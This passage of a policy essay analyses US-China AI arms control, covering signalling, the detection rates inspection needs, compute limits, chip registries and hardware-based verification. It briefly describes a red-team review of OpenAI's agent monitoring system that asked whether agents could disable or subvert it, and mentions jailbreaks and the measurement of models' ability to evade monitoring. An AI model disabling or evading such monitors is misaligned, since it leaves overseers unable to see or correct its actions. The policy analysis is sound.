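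American officials have the opposite suspicion, that Chinese requests for access are attempts to acquire the technology. A Chinese laboratory might ask, for sound safety reasons, to test an American model for dangerous abilities or to learn which jailbreaks defeat its safeguards. But long sessions with a model produce the kind of material used in distillation, and the Kratsios memo listed jailbreaks among the tools of the copying campaigns. Given Megaspeed and the 24,000 accounts, an American official has grounds for refusing even a sincere request.

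Defences against copying can also interfere with safety testing. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, to make the copied data less valuable. A company might mistake a Chinese safety team for a distiller if the team ran thousands of test questions. The team could not then be sure that the model's answers were genuine, and its results would be less useful to both governments.

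Xiao also argues that in Western security practice trust can grow out of rules and transparency, whereas Chinese diplomacy more often treats it as a condition for cooperating at all. If that is right, Chinese officials may see an American offer to build trust by exchanging technical data as a request to take the risk first. But the contrast is probably too neat. Lim and Kok quote Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Xiao's centre, as welcoming the proposed incident alert system because it does not require strategic trust first. The United States has also often demanded better Chinese behaviour before it would negotiate.

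### Signals that could change a belief

Kydd's answer to mistrust is the costly signal, an act with drawbacks that a trustworthy government would accept and an untrustworthy one would not. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing is willing to keep an agreement. Beijing then declares that AI must remain under human control. If a willing government would say this 95% of the time and an unwilling one 90%, Washington should raise its estimate only to about 51%. If Beijing instead does something that a willing government would do 80% of the time and an unwilling one only 20%, the estimate should rise to 80%, above the two-thirds that restraint requires in the first version of the example.

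The same reasoning applies to hostile acts. A government that would gladly keep an agreement might still restrict chip exports or promote its own models while no agreement exists. If an unwilling government would act in much the same way, observers can learn little from these acts about whether a government is willing. Both governments have probably drawn stronger conclusions from the disputes of 2026 than the evidence supports. This reflects a habit Jervis described, in which leaders know that their own precautions are defensive, assume that the other side knows it too, and so take its alarm as a sign of bad intentions.

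Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. American leaders who had doubted his speeches found these steps harder to dismiss, because a government planning to attack Western Europe would have needed the troops. But the Soviet economy was failing, so Gorbachev could see large benefits in smaller forces. Neither Washington nor Beijing has a comparable reason to give up a lead in AI.

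Most of what the two governments offered each other in 2026 required little sacrifice. Xi gave up little by calling for human control of AI. The United States also gave up little by permitting Nvidia to sell chips to China, since an American government that wanted only to win the AI race might still want its companies to earn Chinese revenue, and no chips had shipped by late April.

The United States could send a stronger signal by promptly warning Chinese software maintainers of flaws that models such as Mythos find in their programs. A government planning to exploit the flaws would lose that chance by reporting them, while one that wanted only defence would lose little. The United States could do this without giving China the model. However, Beijing could not tell whether Washington had kept other flaws to itself.

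The closest equivalent for China would be to shut down the transfer stations and punish companies that use them. If distillation is the core of Chinese developers' strategy, as the American agencies say, a government bent on racing would lose a great deal by doing this. American companies could partly check the result by watching for suspicious traffic. Beijing would have to act on an accusation that it calls groundless, but it could present the step as a campaign against fraudulent accounts. It could also ask a developer to delay an open-weight release until safety tests were complete, and Chinese companies would lose users abroad as a result.

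Xiao makes a more modest proposal in a September article, that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Beijing could learn something from an American pause because politicians in the United States make one politically risky. Senate bills would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China and require the Commerce Department to track the chips, ABC News reports, and an administration that waits risks looking weak. The November chip rule, released three days before the Shenzhen meeting, was the kind of step Xiao had advised against. Xiao also faults Beijing for not publishing an agenda for the talks, which left the United States to set most of the terms. Publishing one would be a weak signal, since any government could do it, but it would at least let Washington compare China's requests with its stated fears.

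Proposals to trade chips for safety commitments would involve much larger concessions and so would test trust more. The smaller steps might raise an estimate of p from 50% to 60%. That is still too low for the limit in the first table, where a government that restrains alone gets 0, but high enough for a narrower exchange where it still gets 1.

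## Why limits on AI are hard to verify

A government that doubts the other side's motives can still accept a limit if it expects to discover a violation early enough to respond. Good verification can therefore make up for some of the trust that Washington and Beijing lack. The payoffs from the earlier example give a rough idea of how good verification would have to be.

### How often inspectors must catch a cheat

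In the harder version of the example, racing alone is worth 5, mutual restraint 4, mutual racing 2 and restraining alone 0, so a government does better by racing even if it trusts the other side to hold back. A government that races secretly has some chance, d, of being caught before it has built a lasting lead. If it is caught, the other side starts racing too, and the cheat ends up with 2 instead of 5. A government that is sure of the other's restraint therefore gets 4 by keeping the agreement and 5(1−d) + 2d on average by breaking it. Keeping it is at least as good if 5(1−d) + 2d ≤ 4, or d ≥ 1/3.

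Catching one cheat in three is enough only if a government is completely confident that the other side will show restraint. Let p again be the chance that it does. A government that keeps the agreement gets 4 if the other side does too. If the other side cheats, the government gets 2 when it finds out in time and 0 when it doesn't. Keeping the agreement is worth 4p + 2d(1−p), while racing is worth p(5−3d) + 2(1−p). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as racing when p ≥ 2(1−d)/(1+d).

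| Chance of catching a cheat in time (d) | Trust needed (p) |
| --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 67% |
| 2/3 | 40% |
| 4/5 | 22% |

If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the harder version would need only as much trust as the easier one would without inspectors. If they caught four in five, two governments could reach an agreement even if each thought the other would probably cheat.

The threshold for d rises when racing alone is worth more. If it were worth 8, d would have to reach 2/3 even for a government certain of the other's restraint. False alarms also raise the threshold. With the original payoffs, if there is a one-in-four chance that a mistaken accusation wrecks an agreement both sides are keeping, mutual restraint is worth only 3.5 on average, and d must reach 1/2.

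The victim also has to act on what it finds. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect negotiations. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty offers some support for this. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it in July 2014 but did not leave until August 2019. If inspectors find 60% of violations and their government responds in time to half of those, d is only 30%, which is low enough to make cheating worthwhile.

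### Why models are harder to count than missiles

Compliance with that treaty was unusually easy to verify. Ballistic missiles are large, are made in factories and have no civilian use, and cutting one up destroys it permanently.

A model's trained parameters, or weights, are a file of numbers. At one byte per weight, Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A developer could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy. A ban on possessing a particular model is therefore nearly impossible to verify, and most proposals for limits instead cover training or running models, which requires hardware.

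The same chips can train a model to pick targets or to translate contracts, and often one model does both. An inspector who finds 50,000 chips in a building therefore learns very little about what they are for.

Capability also depends on algorithms. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer calculations, so a limit on compute set in one year permits a stronger model the next. A better method may be a few lines of code or an idea in a researcher's head, which is hard for inspectors to detect.

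Much of the work also no longer has to happen in one place. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining. This requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, so they usually sit in one data centre or a few closely linked ones. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which separate groups of machines can do before sending back the results. Finished models are even easier to run in separate places, since many open-weight models can each fit on one server with eight chips. Verifying an agreement that covered reinforcement learning or use would therefore mean monitoring far more sites than verifying one that covered only pretraining.

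### How large a hidden training run would be

The number of chips a training run needs is its total operations divided by the seconds available and by the useful operations each chip performs per second. A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds. An Nvidia H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer gets perhaps 4×10¹⁴. A newer B200 delivers about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Counting servers and cooling, each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts and each B200 about 2 kilowatts.

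| Run lasting 90 days | H100 chips | Power | B200 chips | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 | 450 MW | 130,000 | 260 MW |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1,300 | 2.6 MW |

The larger run uses about fifty times the compute that outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. The smaller one uses just enough for the European Union's AI Act to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks.

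Even on the newer chips, the larger run needs as much electricity as about 200,000 American homes. Satellites can detect the buildings and cooling plant, and the grid operator has to know about the load. The smaller run needs about as much electricity as a large hospital and would fit in an ordinary warehouse. Foreign intelligence would probably notice a secret site built for the larger run but could easily miss one built for the smaller run.

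A developer evading a limit could move from the first row towards the second in several ways. Spreading the larger run over a year reduces the hardware and power it needs to about 32,000 B200s and 64 megawatts. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did for its V3 model, can nearly halve the number of chips. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, then after four years a developer could match today's 10²⁷-operation run with about 1.2×10²⁵ operations. A limit meant to hold capability steady would therefore have to fall each year, and lower limits are harder to monitor.

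A government might not need a secret site to break a limit on AI training. Both countries have large data centres with ordinary customers, and a company could run forbidden training in one of them alongside permitted work. The power draw would look much the same. Observing the building from outside can help verify a limit on how many chips a country owns or switches on, but verifying a limit on what the chips compute requires some view of what happens inside.

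Because the supplier has leverage, the November chip rule can set a low threshold, equal to only about 300 B200s, or less than a quarter of what the smaller run needs. But the rule depends on American control over who gets the chips and on what sellers and operators know about their customers. It does not help count chips that Chinese companies design and make in China.

### What inspection gives away

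In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman explain that monitoring, such as letting inspectors in, has to make a state's arming transparent enough to assure the other side of compliance, but not so transparent that it threatens the state's own security. They consider this the main impediment to arms control. In an online appendix, they extend their model to the case where both sides may arm, which is closer to the American and Chinese position, and the main results still hold.

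To add this trade-off to the running example, suppose inspections lower each government's payoff by c through lost secrets, whether or not it cheats. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 − c. If c is more than 2, both governments would do better to race with no agreement. So they need a kind of inspection with d of at least 1/3 and c of at most 2. Counting buildings from the road might catch one cheat in ten and lower each payoff by 0.1. Full access to a developer's code and training records might catch nine in ten but lower each payoff by 3. Neither meets both conditions, and there may be no method in between that does. The country with the better technology also has more to lose, so the same visit could harm Washington much more than Beijing.

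One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, when United Nations inspectors searched the country for banned weapons. The security services that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him, and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on them. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of these services. Iraq had by then got rid of most of its banned weapons. It looked guilty because it obstructed the visits that might have proved this, but it did so partly to protect Saddam.

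During much of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided the need for on-site inspections by limiting things they could count from a distance. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, in 1972, capped missile silos and submarine launch tubes, which satellites could photograph, but not warheads. For AI, the closest equivalents to silos are large data centres and their power supplies.

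The records needed to check whether a training run complied with a limit are also valuable to a rival. An inspector could learn from the logs how much compute a developer used, and from the logs and code together how it managed with less. The inspector could memorise a method without copying a file. Access to the weights would be worse, since anyone who copied them would have the model. Americans who fear distillation would therefore object even more strongly to a Chinese inspector than to a Chinese safety tester, and Chinese officials could suspect that American inspectors were mapping data centres for a future cyberattack.

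Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* examines why some technologies with both civilian and military uses are easier to control than others, based on how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to see more to detect a violation. When the technology is deeply embedded, inspections expose more information that has nothing to do with the agreement. Frontier AI presents both problems, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and it is deeply embedded in both sectors.

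States have negotiated controls on dual-use technologies before, including nuclear reactors, rockets, aircraft and ships, all of which have civilian counterparts. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bomb designers want around 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference in a sample without learning how the reactor works. Nobody has found a comparable measurement that separates permitted from forbidden AI training and reveals little else.

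An analysis in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, looked beyond the American-Russian record and found that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, provided negotiators balance transparency against secrecy. Vaynman has since written a book on why some rivals accept intrusive inspection and others settle for very little. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), she finds that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreement possible.

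### The dispute over a yardstick

Missile negotiators could set a limit in kilometres of range, but in late 2026 the two leading American AI developers disagreed about what to measure, even though both said they wanted some way to pace AI.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that developers compare models by how well they predict text. At each point in a text it has not seen, a model assigns a probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. The model's loss is the average of −ln(probability) over all the tokens, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so both are lower when the model predicts better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

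Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities mostly come from progress on this measure. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he expected further transformative abilities once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross the first until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, also called a week later for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up.

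This measure has an advantage over counting chips because it reflects better algorithms, which let a developer reach a lower loss on the same hardware. Staff at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, welcomed it partly for that reason, in comments collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored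 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily change its training in ways that worsen the measured loss without weakening the model. A small change would be enough to cross the window Pachocki named. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a rise in loss from 0.68 to 0.70 means that the typical probability the model gives the correct token falls from about 50.7% to 49.7%. A government hiding a model from inspectors could produce that drop by slightly blurring the model's probabilities before the inspectors tested it.

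The third is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also infers from Kaplan's reply that developers waiting at the limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

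*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose about half as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the leading closed models behave the same way, which the paper does not assume, a cap on pretraining could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller if developers put more effort into the other stages.

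The developers' figures are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91. One company splits the passage into 130 tokens and reports a loss of 0.70 per token, while the other splits it into 180 and reports 0.51. Dividing by the number of characters rather than tokens would remove this problem. But Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company also measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves. A shared test text would help, if both companies could agree on one and keep it out of their training data.

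Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. Tests of ability become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions on which the best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% by 2023. Errors in the questions make it impossible to score much above 93% honestly, so the test can no longer distinguish between strong models. A test of a finished model also comes late for an agreement meant to stop its training, which lowers d.

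Governments could still write a rough limit using two or three imperfect measures, and might prefer that to waiting for a good one. But every disagreement over units makes it easier for a party that cheated to defend itself, and gives even honest parties an excuse to doubt the result.

### What METR's inspectors met

METR carried out two reviews in 2026 that give some idea of what inspection inside an AI company is like. The companies had agreed to the visits, and no foreign government was involved.

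The first took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents for misbehaviour. They could read the company's code, the monitors' instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They tried to estimate how much of the agents' work the system covered and whether an agent could disable or subvert it. They found several new vulnerabilities and described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI.

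Two outsiders learned a great deal in three weeks, which is encouraging. But the result also suggests that a developer may not know whether it is complying. If a treaty required developers to monitor their agents, a government could sincerely report that they did and be wrong. The findings also dated quickly, because the review covered the system as of 21 July and OpenAI was already changing it. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

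That article is mainly about the second review, in which METR asked how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR spent over eleven weeks there, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training compute, test results, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

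METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, which complicates any agreement that relies on counting chips. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of it.

Outsiders cannot check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to remove this evidence, though METR could disclose that it had done so. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. An inspector enforcing a promise to slow down would probably want to know this split.

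Anthropic's reasons fit Coe and Vaynman's theory closely. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, including details of compute and training. It therefore gives evaluators access similar to an employee's and has them publish reasoned conclusions. This is a sensible compromise for the public, since METR has a reputation to protect and took no payment for the review. But Beijing would have to trust an American non-profit's word about an American company. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

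Even with the data in hand, METR's reviewers and Anthropic interpreted a threshold differently. In August Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated from one of the report's indicators that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This was a dispute about wording between friendly parties, but with an uncertainty running from 1.3 to 3, one rival government could declare a violation and the other deny it, citing the same evidence.

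A treaty could give inspectors some powers that METR lacked, such as a legal right to records that a company would rather withhold, but it would also make them a target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. An inspectorate that held training records from both countries would attract more capable attackers, including the intelligence services of the two governments it was inspecting.

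## Methods proposed for checking compliance

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with chips, because only a few factories can make the advanced ones. The best-known early version is Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes that each chip save a fingerprint, at random moments, of the model held in its memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors could use these records to trace each fingerprint to a particular run. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build a large cluster out of unlisted ones.

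*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, splits the task into four questions. Did a developer's declared work happen as described? Did it obey the rules? Were the declared data centres used for anything else? Are there undeclared data centres? A government that meant to cheat would choose the method inspectors were least likely to notice, so the chance of catching it, d, is only about as high as the chance of detecting that method. If inspectors caught 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, d would be about 20%, below the one-third that the earlier example required even between governments that fully trusted each other.

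The RAND paper describes six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle be used to answer all four questions. Combining several helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons. Three methods that each caught 30% of cheats independently would together catch 66%, and the trust needed for an agreement would fall to a little over 40%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a security service that can silence whistleblowers can probably also coach the people inspectors interview.

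### Counting chips from the factory

A chip registry records where each advanced chip is and who owns it. Chipmakers would report what they produce, owners would report sales, moves and scrapped hardware, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the list. The inspectors would learn the size and location of each data centre, but not what it computes.

Governments could probably tolerate disclosing where data centres are. Baker and colleagues point out that these locations are much less useful to a competitor than code or model weights, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. An accurate registry would also have helped to settle whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China.

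Older chips are a problem because governments would have to trace them after they were sold. Companies had sold hundreds of thousands of them before Shavit wrote, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. China would also have to let inspectors count the output of its own chip factories.

Parts of a registry are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness, lists trade data analysis among those governments could use now. It describes software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays as likely to be ready soon. The chip answers messages from servers at known places, and since signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is close to the server.

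### Finding data centres from outside

Satellites can photograph construction sites, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared cameras can detect waste heat. This requires no cooperation from the country being observed, which cannot easily refuse it. Analysts learn where a large site is and roughly how many chips its power supply could support, but not what the chips compute.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined government could keep some sites out of view. But hiding a site requires contractors and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Power records are more precise than photographs, since a data centre's consumption is high and steady. However, a utility would have to hand over the records, and many other industries also use a lot of electricity.

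AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University in Sweden, proposes a global monitoring network that would combine data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services with measurements volunteered by companies. An unexplained anomaly would trigger an inspection automatically, on the grounds that states rarely use a right to accuse one another, especially when the suspect has a powerful ally. The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention supports this reasoning. Its members can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, but none has done so in more than 25 years.

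If inspections were triggered automatically, Washington and Beijing would not have to decide whether to make an accusation in the middle of trade talks. But faulty readings would also send inspectors into data centres. Each government would probably want a chance to explain an anomaly before an inspection, and that would take time.

### Inspections and seals

On a visit, inspectors can compare chips' serial numbers with the registry, look for hidden rooms and check seals that show whether anyone has opened a server. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already uses similar methods. It visits plants during construction to confirm that they match their declared designs, and it installs cameras built to show signs of tampering. Data centres already have security cameras, so the equipment is familiar.

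On-site inspections require the owner to grant access, and inspectors may notice more than the agreement covers. Shavit suggested that owners could instead remove the storage drives from selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site. This would suit a military or a secretive company, though inspectors would no longer see the building.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a share q of a country's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run, a random sample of s chips will miss all of that evidence with probability (1−q)ˢ. For a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, s must be about 2.3/q. Shavit considered a scenario with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations spread over a year. The run would occupy about 106 chips, or roughly one in 100,000. Detecting it within 30 days of its end would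 take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 of these, the work would require 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021.

The number falls quickly for larger runs. By the same formula, a run of 10²⁷ operations would require about 2,300 inspections a year, which two or three people could carry out. The number rises in proportion to the world's supply of chips. Shavit's figure leaves out analysts, translators and lawyers, so the full staff would be considerably larger.

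Governments could start physical inspections now, but the 232 inspectors could check compliance only if the registry included the chips and the chips stored fingerprints for them to read. Without the fingerprints, a visit would confirm little more than the number of chips at a site.

### Security features inside chips

Chips could produce such evidence themselves, mainly through two existing features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. Confidential computing lets several parties put encrypted data into a program they have all examined, and the chip signs the result without showing any party the others' data. An inspector could use both features to check whether a certain model came from a certain dataset and code, or whether it passed a safety test, and learn only "yes" or "no".

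Confidential computing offers the closest view of a computation of any method. It has also been tried in practice, in confidential safety tests that the British government's AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it.

When rivals check each other's compliance, however, the suspected party owns the chip and has years to tamper with it in private. American inspectors would have to rely on security features that Huawei designed, and Chinese inspectors on features that Nvidia designed. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

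Such features have also had security flaws. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in related Intel and AMD technology in 2024. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and that would cover only about as many chips as Nvidia sold in 2023.

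Some designs go further and lock a chip unless it receives regular permission to run. A lock would enforce an agreement as well as verify it, but a government that accepted one would risk letting a rival shut down its AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* places off switches, on-chip meters and proof of training in the research stage, and says that treaties need these mechanisms most. Harack and colleagues expect that after engineers finish a new feature, chips with it would take several years to become a meaningful part of the world's supply.

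### Confirming a computation without seeing the model

Engineers have therefore turned to devices outside the chip, which they can add to existing data centres and both sides can take apart. Most of these designs rely on a hash, a short string calculated from a file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash to confirm that the file is unchanged, but the hash alone does not reveal the file's contents.

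*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing a tap on every cable that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps hash and timestamp all the traffic, and the operator keeps the data. Later, an auditor picks some of the traffic, and the operator must send the original data to a secure facility. A computer there confirms that the data matches the hashes and checks whether the work the operator declared would have produced it. For example, if a company says it was running an approved chatbot, the facility can give the same model the same questions and compare the answers. The auditor learns whether they matched but does not see the model.

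Spot checks are enough here too. If an operator had falsified 1% of its records, an auditor who tested 300 of them at random would find at least one false record 95% of the time, provided each test was reliable. Reliable tests are difficult to make because the same model can give slightly different results for the same input on different hardware. The facility has to allow for these small differences without accepting a false record.

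The facility is the most politically sensitive part. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard, and in which neither could read the other's data. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that tools like these could make agreements credible without making states or companies expose their secrets. In the earlier example, they would raise d while keeping c, the harm from lost secrets, low. But the operator would still have to send its most valuable files out of its own building, to a place that both countries' intelligence services would badly want to enter.

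Sensors offer a second check on the same declarations. A processor's power use depends on what it is doing, so an inspector can estimate how much computing a site has done and check whether the declared work accounts for it. The sensor needs no access to data and reveals little about the model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200, on instrumented equipment, to compare a chip's activity with what its owner declared.

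Estimates of how soon these methods could work differ. Harack and colleagues think that with focused effort, engineers could design, build and deploy devices outside the chip in perhaps as little as several months. The devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival governments could produce them together in an older chip factory. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the strongest taps would watch traffic between individual chips, and manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the chip to fit them. Precise sensors might require one device per chip, or millions in total. Both estimates could be right, because several months may be enough to build a tap for the edge of a data centre, but not to set up the neutral facility, run the tests and train the staff that make its records useful.

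### The trials of 2026

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an early survey, called in 2024 for exercises in which experts try to defeat a verification system. By 2026, a few engineers had begun to build equipment that others could attack (Perrigo, 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*).

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of H200s, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The paper lists three claims that such a system might test: that a cluster is only running models, not training them; that the model in use is the one that passed certain safety tests; and that a training run follows agreed code and data.

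*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the start-up Lucid Computing, describes the company's 18-month project with a government-funded European research institute. The project uses two servers with eight H100 chips each. The equipment is meant to confirm where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute's testers choose how to attack it, Lucid does not review their plan in advance, and the partners have agreed to publish failures as well as successes. One target is to estimate computing work from power use to within 10%.

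Lucid has a commercial interest in the field, but it writes that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a status report by Amodo that found significant progress on the algorithms but rated recomputation server security, tap installation and physical audits as not on track. Adversarial testing of recomputation had not started.

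Several of these projects resemble Cankaya's designs. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya and colleagues, presents a full system as a working draft and invites diplomats and engineers to say what is wrong with it. None of the taps or sensors solves the problem of data centres that inspectors do not know about, which the paper leaves outside its scope.

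### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People who know about a hidden data centre can reveal it as easily as they can reveal a false record. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and ran the data centres. A government trying to hide such work would have to keep a similar number of people quiet, or do the work with far fewer.

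The RAND paper outlines a whistleblower programme in which employees would see some of their employer's declarations and regularly meet inspectors in person. The meetings would need to be regular because an employer could otherwise notice who had asked for one. The programme could offer anonymity and financial rewards, and could limit questions to whether the declarations are true, to protect trade secrets. Interviews would work similarly, except that inspectors would look for contradictions between the accounts of people who may not want to help.

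Personnel methods are cheap, need no new technology and could start soon after an agreement, but nobody can say in advance how often they would work. An engineer in either country who spoke to a rival government's inspectors could face prosecution unless the agreement and domestic law protected them, and many would doubt that the protection was real. A small, carefully vetted team might keep a secret for years. Teams may also shrink as AI does more of the coding, although people would still build and pay for the data centres. Harack and colleagues would use personnel methods alongside others rather than rest an agreement on them alone.

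Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into networks without the other country's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. But an agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing a source, and other countries may not believe it. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of intelligence, later found to be wrong, that Iraq had banned weapons. China would have good reason to ask for more evidence than an American agency's claim.

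### A rule that large training runs be declared

Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed to tell each other about every training run above 10²⁶ operations, naming the developer, the site and the total compute. Completing a run of that size in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s drawing 45 megawatts, or 13,000 B200s drawing 26 megawatts. Suppose also that one country has five million chips, each as fast as an H100.

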